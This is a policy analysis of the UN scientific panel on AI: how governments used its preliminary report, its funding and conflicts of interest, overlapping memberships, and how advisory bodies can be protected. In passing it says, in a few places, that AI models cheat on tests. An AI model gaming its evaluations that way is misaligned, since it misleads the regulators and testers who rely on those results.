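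António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the opening session that the science carried three warnings, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power behind it and the loss of shared truth. He then set out four priorities, recorded in *Setting the Scene*, an unofficial UN transcript. One of them, common methods for evaluating the most advanced systems, closely fits the panel's findings. But Guterres had launched an initiative on data centres' environmental footprint two weeks earlier, and more than 20 countries had already nominated centres for a planned network on AI skills. The report couldn't have prompted either of these, though it may have made them easier to promote.

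The Dialogue's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, nine weeks after the meeting. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw governments and others starting to agree. The table compares these areas with some of the panel's findings.

| What the panel reported | Nearest point in the co-chairs' four areas |
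|---|---|
| Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models | Divides in skills and in technical and institutional capacity persist, and need sustained investment |
| A few firms and countries hold most of the computing power | Divides in computing power affect which countries can develop and govern AI; no mention of firms' power |
| AI affects human rights and the safety of children | Human rights, and children's protection in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system |
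| AI is advancing faster than science and governments can follow | Opportunities need weighing against risks; no mention of speed |
| Few people have measured whether AI rules work | Countries should cooperate and make their approaches compatible; no mention of measuring results |

The four areas of agreement closely match the panel's findings on capacity and rights, but poorly match its more urgent findings. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, had warned that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The gap between capabilities and safeguards came up in Geneva, according to the Global Network Initiative, but it isn't one of the four areas.

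Even the close matches may owe little to the report. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Given those submissions, the co-chairs would probably have emphasised capacity even if the panel had published nothing.

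The four areas also don't fully match what governments said. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to human rights in the statements from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned human rights law. The co-chairs therefore seem to have seen more agreement on rights than the statements contain. The scholars think access to AI technology is the one shared theme that could lead to real commitments.

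The Dialogue takes no binding decisions, so the report had none to change, and it would be unfair to conclude that governments rejected the science. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that the summary has less political weight because nobody negotiated it. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the session on safety, proposed a more modest test in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), published the same day as the report. For her, one measure of success was a shared commitment to building scientific consensus, including closer links between the panel and the government institutes that test models. The four areas include a call for more coherence among existing initiatives, but no such commitment.

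The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test of whether officials use the panel's evidence. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks for governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those priorities will feed into a wider UN review in September 2027. The panel's next annual report will inform the meeting. Its influence would be visible if the panel published it at least six weeks before the meeting and the co-chairs released a draft of the priorities before the report came out, because anyone could then compare the draft with the final text.

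### Letting officials frame the question

Climate policy has a well-documented case of an international assessment that changed a law. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC published that report in October 2018. At a UN conference two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting formally "welcome" it, even though governments had approved its summary.

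The report had much more effect in Britain. A week after it came out, ministers asked the Climate Change Committee, their statutory adviser, whether the country's target for cutting emissions was still right. The committee recommended net zero by 2050 in May 2019, and Parliament adopted that target in June. Parliament could act this quickly because the Climate Change Act already contained a target, an 80% cut, which ministers could replace by a short order. As in the American cities, officials used the finding to change something already in place.

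The case suggests that, for AI, an international forum may be the wrong place to judge whether governments use evidence, since one hostile government can spoil a joint text while others act at home. It also suggests that an international report is more useful to a country that has its own advisers to turn it into a specific proposal. It gives weaker support for letting officials frame the questions, because the governments that snubbed the report had also taken part in requesting it. Similarly, the American cities helped design their trials and got answers to questions they cared about, but they adopted only 27% of the messages. Helping to frame a question probably makes the answer more relevant, but it doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

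### Scientists in legislatures and government offices

Most legislators don't have time to read a long assessment of AI, so some parliaments employ staff to summarize research for them. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes briefings of about four pages and has outside experts review them. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and now relies on the Congressional Research Service and a technology team in the Government Accountability Office.

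Research on these offices mostly describes what they do and how members value them, which isn't evidence that they change votes. The Brazilian experiment provides some indirect support by showing that a clear briefing can change what a political leader does. Staff can also answer a follow-up question the same afternoon, which a report can't. Scientific training may not protect them from bias, though. The participants in Vivalt and Coville's experiments, who included researchers, neglected confidence intervals as a group. A legislative office would do well to state in words how uncertain each finding is rather than rely on readers to work it out from the numbers.

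Fellowships bring in experts for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has done the same for technologists since 2016. A fellow who knows how models cheat on tests can be very useful to a committee writing a law on AI testing, but the committee loses that knowledge when the fellow leaves. Outside funders also often pay the fellow's salary and may have views on the law.

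Fellowships can also train officials. On the second day in Geneva, UN agencies launched a page listing their AI fellowships and training, part of a hub covering more than 1,000 UN projects on AI. In the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, another unofficial transcript, a UNESCO official reported 508 AI tools and 498 research products but only 152 items for training and outcome reporting. If agencies seldom report outcomes, it is hard to tell which of these fellowships help officials use evidence.

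### A duty to reply

A law can also require officials to answer advice in public. The US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to respond in writing to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and must give reasons for refusing one. In Britain, the government must answer the Climate Change Committee's yearly progress report by 15 October. If ministers set an emissions limit that differs from the one the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons.

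British ministers have usually set the limits at the level the committee recommended. The duty to explain may have helped, though the committee may also avoid recommending anything that ministers would refuse. But the committee has repeatedly reported that the government's policies weren't enough to meet the limits it had accepted. A duty to reply therefore seems to have more effect on what governments promise than on what they do.

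Even so, a reply makes it much easier to tell the kinds of use apart, because it records a date and a reason. Officials who have to reply must also address findings they would rather leave out. The EU AI Office can close a warning from its scientific panel without giving reasons, and no government has to answer the UN panel. Since the UN panel makes no recommendations, each government could instead reply by naming the findings it disputes and any plans it has changed because of the panel's findings. A ministry with two people working on AI would struggle to do this every year, so regional groups could reply jointly.

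### Participation by poorer countries

The IPCC has gradually brought in more scientists from poorer countries, whose absence had damaged its standing in its early years. Of the 721 authors it chose in 2018 for its sixth assessment, 44% came from developing countries and economies in transition, compared with 37% for the fifth. It also runs a trust fund that pays for travel by scientists from these countries. The UN's AI panel has avoided the IPCC's early problem by having members from every region from the start.

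A report is more acceptable in a region when some of its authors come from there, but ministries still need staff who can apply the findings. A government that can't test a model has little use for a finding that models cheat on tests, which may explain why governments put capacity-building first while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building would also help with safety, because skilled officials would be better able to act on the panel's warnings.

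The IPCC also asks each member government to name a focal point, an office that receives drafts, coordinates comments and nominates authors. The UN panel could do the same at almost no cost. Small countries would then have someone whose job included reading the report, and the panel would know whom to contact a few months later to find out whether anyone had used it.

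## Independence, funding and survival of advisory bodies

Officials are more likely to act on advice if they trust the people who give it, and they can keep acting on it only if the advisory body survives. These two needs can conflict. A body that depends on one government or donor may have to please it to survive, and officials may then trust its advice less. But if a body pleases nobody, it may have no one to defend its budget.

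### Who paid for the UN panel's report

On 8 July 2026, a week after the UN panel published its preliminary report, Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel had not shown its independence from companies or governments. They criticised how it reaches conclusions and how it handles funding and its members' interests. The report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which belongs to the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. It doesn't give the amounts, separate money from help in kind or state any conditions. The panel had also not published any declarations of its members' interests.

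Tucker and colleagues say that this isn't evidence of capture. But the amounts matter, because a donor that gives 60% of a panel's budget could end the panel's work by leaving, while the panel could easily manage without a donor that gives 5%. In the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat thanks the donors and writes that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

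Some members also have ties to donor governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy, according to the UN list of members. Such ties are hard to avoid because governments consult the same leading experts at home. This one is public because Matsuo's biography mentions it, but biographies don't usually list shares or consulting fees.

Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has itself received a grant from the Omidyar Network. It discloses the grant below the article, also without giving the amount.

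### The panel's safeguards

The UN says panel members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. They also have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work, and no UN office has to approve the findings. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the preliminary report, but they answered to the panel on the report's content.

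Most of these safeguards protect members from orders, which are probably not the main danger. A member who owns shares in a chip maker, or whose laboratory relies on a company's free computing power, can have a conflict of interest without being told what to do. Disclosure could address this, but the UN doesn't explain who reads the disclosures or when a member must stay out of a discussion.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI seems to have published little more about its members' interests since July. On 21 September, the UN's page on the members still had short biographies and no declarations of interest. In a press release that day, the panel repeated its assurances about the secretariat and UN approval but didn't mention donors or members' interests. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s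 Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest, after an investigation into the panel's ties to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ties to a donor don't show that anyone changed a finding, but the panel would be in a stronger position if it had published its members' interests before a journalist looked for them. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that conflict-of-interest allegations can undermine a report however competent its authors are. The UN could easily publish the declarations, as the European Commission already does for the EU's scientific panel. Anyone can read Bengio's declaration to the EU panel, but not the one he made to the UN.

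### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke counts four members of the 40-person UN panel whose main job is at a large US technology company. A broader count would add the managing director at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls, and a co-founder of Multiverse Computing, a Spanish AI company. The founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now directs a Chinese research laboratory, is also a member.

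Oweke recalls that governments widely agreed on the need to protect the panel from large technology companies, even while they argued about their own role. There is still a good case for including some company researchers, because they know how developers train and test models, and much of this never appears in published papers. Excluding them wouldn't remove industry's influence, because industry pays for a lot of AI research. The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one company from filling the panel.

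The panel works by "broad consensus" without a published threshold, so a few determined objectors might be able to weaken a sentence. If it decided by majority vote, four members could rarely change the outcome. Outsiders can't tell whether objectors have weakened any sentences.

A member's employer also affects how people hear what the member says. At a UN event in September, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered a question about warnings that AI could kill everyone by saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful", The Straits Times reported. The panel's two co-chairs, neither of whom works for a large AI company, used the same event to call for calmer discussion too. Barral's comment was reasonable, but a critic could easily dismiss it as her company's view.

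The International AI Safety Report draws on companies' knowledge by asking them to review drafts, but leaves the wording to its own writers. The UN panel could do something similar without removing any members. Members who work for a company could supply evidence about its models but take no part in drafting or approving passages about those models. This would not be enough for findings about the whole industry, such as those on the concentration of power, where readers would still need to know which members had company jobs.

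### Disclosure rules elsewhere

Tucker and colleagues compare three international bodies that require experts to declare their interests. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, is the most open, and the IPCC is the least.

| Body | Who sees the declarations | What a conflict can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, through a searchable database | Limits on the expert's role; current employees of drug companies can't join its committees |
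| World Health Organization | Its staff, before a meeting; reports disclose relevant interests | A limited role or exclusion |
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | The expert must resolve the conflict or, in most cases, step down |
| UN panel on AI | Not stated | Not stated |

The IPCC had no formal conflict-of-interest policy for its first two decades. It adopted one in 2011, after an outside review recommended it. Keeping declarations of interest confidential may encourage experts to declare more, but everyone else then has to trust the committee that reviews them.

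The medicines agency's ban on industry employees would be difficult to copy. An expert assessing one drug has an obvious conflict if the manufacturer pays them, but a panel assessing the whole of AI affects almost everyone who works in the field, so a strict ban could exclude much of the relevant expertise. The agency also publishes declarations of interests, which would be much easier to copy. Tucker and colleagues recommend this, along with a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw. To protect members' privacy, the panel could publish financial interests in broad bands instead of exact amounts.

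Declarations of interest should cover more than money from companies. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and such organisations raise money more easily when people take AI's dangers seriously. Researchers whose grants depend on AI's benefits have the opposite interest. Readers should be able to learn about both interests, although neither makes a finding wrong.

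### Evidence that developers produce

An independent expert can still rely on a company's evidence. Tucker and colleagues criticize the UN panel for using evidence from developers and groups close to them, including the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling.

The phrase "close to" developers covers several relationships. A company that tests its own model controls the test and decides whether to publish the result. METR designs and runs its own measurements, although developers sometimes give it special access. A government institute may test an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. A university team can test a public model without asking permission, but it can't see the model before release or read the company's internal records. The panel would have very little to report about unreleased models if it accepted only the kind of evidence the university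 team can gather.

An advisory body can sometimes find better evidence than a company's own account, however. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a critical blog post, traces the report's claims about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos to two of Anthropic's own pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's security programme. If this is right, the panel missed a better source. The UK's AI Security Institute had published its own tests of Mythos Preview in April, about 11 weeks before the panel's report. Those tests also found a marked improvement, so citing them might not have changed the panel's conclusion, but it would have given readers more independent evidence for it.

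The panel will probably need more help from developers. António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further after the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The panel could accept that help and state, for each important finding, who produced the evidence, who paid for it and whether anyone without ties to the developer had repeated the work.

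### When the same people write several reports

Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU's scientific panel. Mila, the institute he founded, helps run the safety report's secretariat and says that several members of its community also contributed to the UN report.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the UN panel's definition of AI focuses on what a system can do and neglects the people who decide how to build and use it. The critic sees Bengio's concern with existential risk in that definition. But the definition is weak evidence of his influence, since 40 people worked on the report and the other co-chair, Maria Ressa, is known for investigating how online platforms cause harm.

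Overlap can reduce the value of several reports even if no individual dominates any of them. Suppose three reports estimate the same quantity, such as how fast a certain capability is growing. Let each estimate have an error with variance σ², and let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two reports. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + 2*ρ*) / 3

An average of *n* fully independent reports would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be equally informative:

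*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

With an illustrative correlation of 0.8, three reports provide as much information as 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15, independent reports. The second and third together add only about 15% of the information that one more independent report would.

The last column of the table applies this to an official who starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false. One supportive report should raise the official's confidence to 75%. The column shows how confident the official should be after three equally supportive reports, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution.

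| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent reports | Confidence after all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |

An official who mistook three closely related reports (with a correlation of 0.8) for independent ones would be 96% confident when 78% was justified. Even an unlimited number of such reports would provide only as much evidence as 1.25 independent ones.

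Nobody has measured the actual correlation, but one person sitting on panels of 40 and 60 members is unlikely to push it as high as 0.8. Shared evidence probably matters more than shared members. If all three bodies rely on METR's estimate and that estimate is wrong, they will make the same mistake whoever chairs them.

Overlapping membership also helps the bodies coordinate. A person who knows the plans for both the UN panel and the safety report makes it easier to divide the work between them. A shared member can also explain to EU officials what an international report meant, or pass on a new concern before the next report comes out. Overlap is useful when the bodies answer different questions, but it becomes a problem when governments use one body to check another. For a few especially important claims, the UN panel could ask members who serve on no other AI panel to judge the original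 studies before they read the safety report.

There is a practical risk as well. If Bengio fell ill or resigned, two international assessments would lose a chair at the same time.

### Political opposition and money at the UN

In August 2025, the United States let the UN General Assembly create the panel by a resolution adopted without a vote. Less than six months later, under the same president, it was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, told the assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate", according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States couldn't block the appointments, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly.

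Opponents can do more damage through the budget. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) warned that the panel would depend on money from member states, especially the United States. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General was to support the panel "within existing resources". When Guterres presented his list of members, a journalist pointed out that the UN was expecting to run out of money in July, the month of the first report. Guterres replied that he had "no doubt" he could find funding, according to a UN transcript.

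The panel named four donors for its first report. The United States wasn't one of them, which gives the panel some protection from US pressure. But the panel also relies on staff from other UN bodies, including UNESCO, which the United States is due to leave at the end of 2026. In January 2026 the US government also announced that it would withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES, on which the panel is modelled.

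Competition within the UN adds to the pressure. Oweke describes agencies lobbying governments for stronger mandates as donations shrink. Governments didn't want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat alone, so other agencies also supply staff, though the office coordinates them. The preliminary report lists two of the office's employees under "Fundraising & Logistics". Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because the office has its own policy aims.

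The panel's members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. This saves money, but AEI points out that it may make it harder for experts from poorer countries to take part. It probably also favours company employees and professors at rich universities, whose employers can afford to give them time. Paying 40 people $500 a day for 50 days a year would cost $1 million, a small sum compared with the £66 million a year that Britain gives its testing institute.

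### How advisory bodies close or change

The US Office of Technology Assessment had stronger legal protection than most AI advisory bodies have today. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to study technology for both chambers. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office produced about 750 reports. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they looked for cuts to Congress's own budget. They stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995.

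Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, but the office has had no money or staff for three decades. Members of Congress have tried several times to revive it, without success. They were its main users and also controlled its budget, and too few of them thought its reports worth defending. Many of those reports took more than a year to produce, so some reached Congress after the debate they were meant to inform.

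The British and American AI institutes kept their funding in 2025 but changed what they worked on. In February the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In June the US government replaced its AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Both institutes continued to test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities.

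Adapting helped the institutes survive, and the British one later received much more money. There are reasonable arguments for concentrating on security, including that few outsiders have the classified knowledge needed to test it. But when an institute drops a subject that ministers no longer favour, they may stop receiving evidence on the questions they least want answered. Researchers elsewhere can study bias, but without the same access to unreleased models.

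### Four ways to protect an advisory body

| Arrangement | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year fund | One bad budget year | Donors don't renew it |
| Statutory footing | A minister closing the body or changing its job | The legislature stops the money |
| Pooled contributions | One donor paying for, and influencing, a particular report | A large donor leaves |
| Staggered terms | Losing every member at once | Governments leave seats empty |

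Under the Montreal Protocol, governments refill a shared fund every three years to help developing countries comply with the treaty. A three-year fund for the UN panel would match its members' terms, and a dispute over one report couldn't immediately threaten funding for the next. However, a body with guaranteed money has less reason to notice if nobody reads its work. Donors could therefore ask for an outside review in the second year, limited to whether the reports were timely and useful.

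A statute makes it harder for one minister to change an institute's purpose, and such protection would have helped the British and American institutes in 2025. A statute works best alongside a funding commitment, as the closure in 1995 shows. The UN panel's nearest equivalent to a statute is its resolution, which the General Assembly can amend. The panel's legal existence therefore looks more secure than its budget.

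Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that nobody can connect a government's donation to a particular output. The IPCC has a pooled trust fund, and when the United States stopped contributing in 2017, other governments gave more. If a donor that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves, the others must increase their contributions by *s* / (1 − *s*) to keep the budget unchanged. That is 25% if the donor paid a fifth of the budget, but 67% if it paid two fifths. Capping each donor's share at 20% would limit both the funding lost when a donor leaves and the influence of any one donor.

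Companies could also pay into such a pool. The US Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study air pollution, was designed to draw roughly equal funding from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, so neither could easily dismiss its findings as the other's. An AI body would need to give companies no say in its choice of questions and authors. A compulsory levy would be safer than donations because a company could not threaten to withdraw its money.

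All 40 members of the UN panel serve the same term, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Unless the General Assembly reappoints some of them, an entirely new panel could have to produce its first report as quickly as the current one did in 2026, less than five months after its appointment. For the next panel, the assembly could draw lots to give 13 members one-year terms, 13 two-year terms and 14 three-year terms, then appoint every successor for three years. At least 26 experienced members would then remain after each change.

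The disadvantage of staggered terms is that the assembly would have to make appointments every year, giving opponents an annual chance to force a vote. They could also try to keep seats empty. The US Federal Election Commission has staggered terms, but has several times lacked the four members it needs to act. The assembly could prevent this by letting members stay until it appoints their successors.
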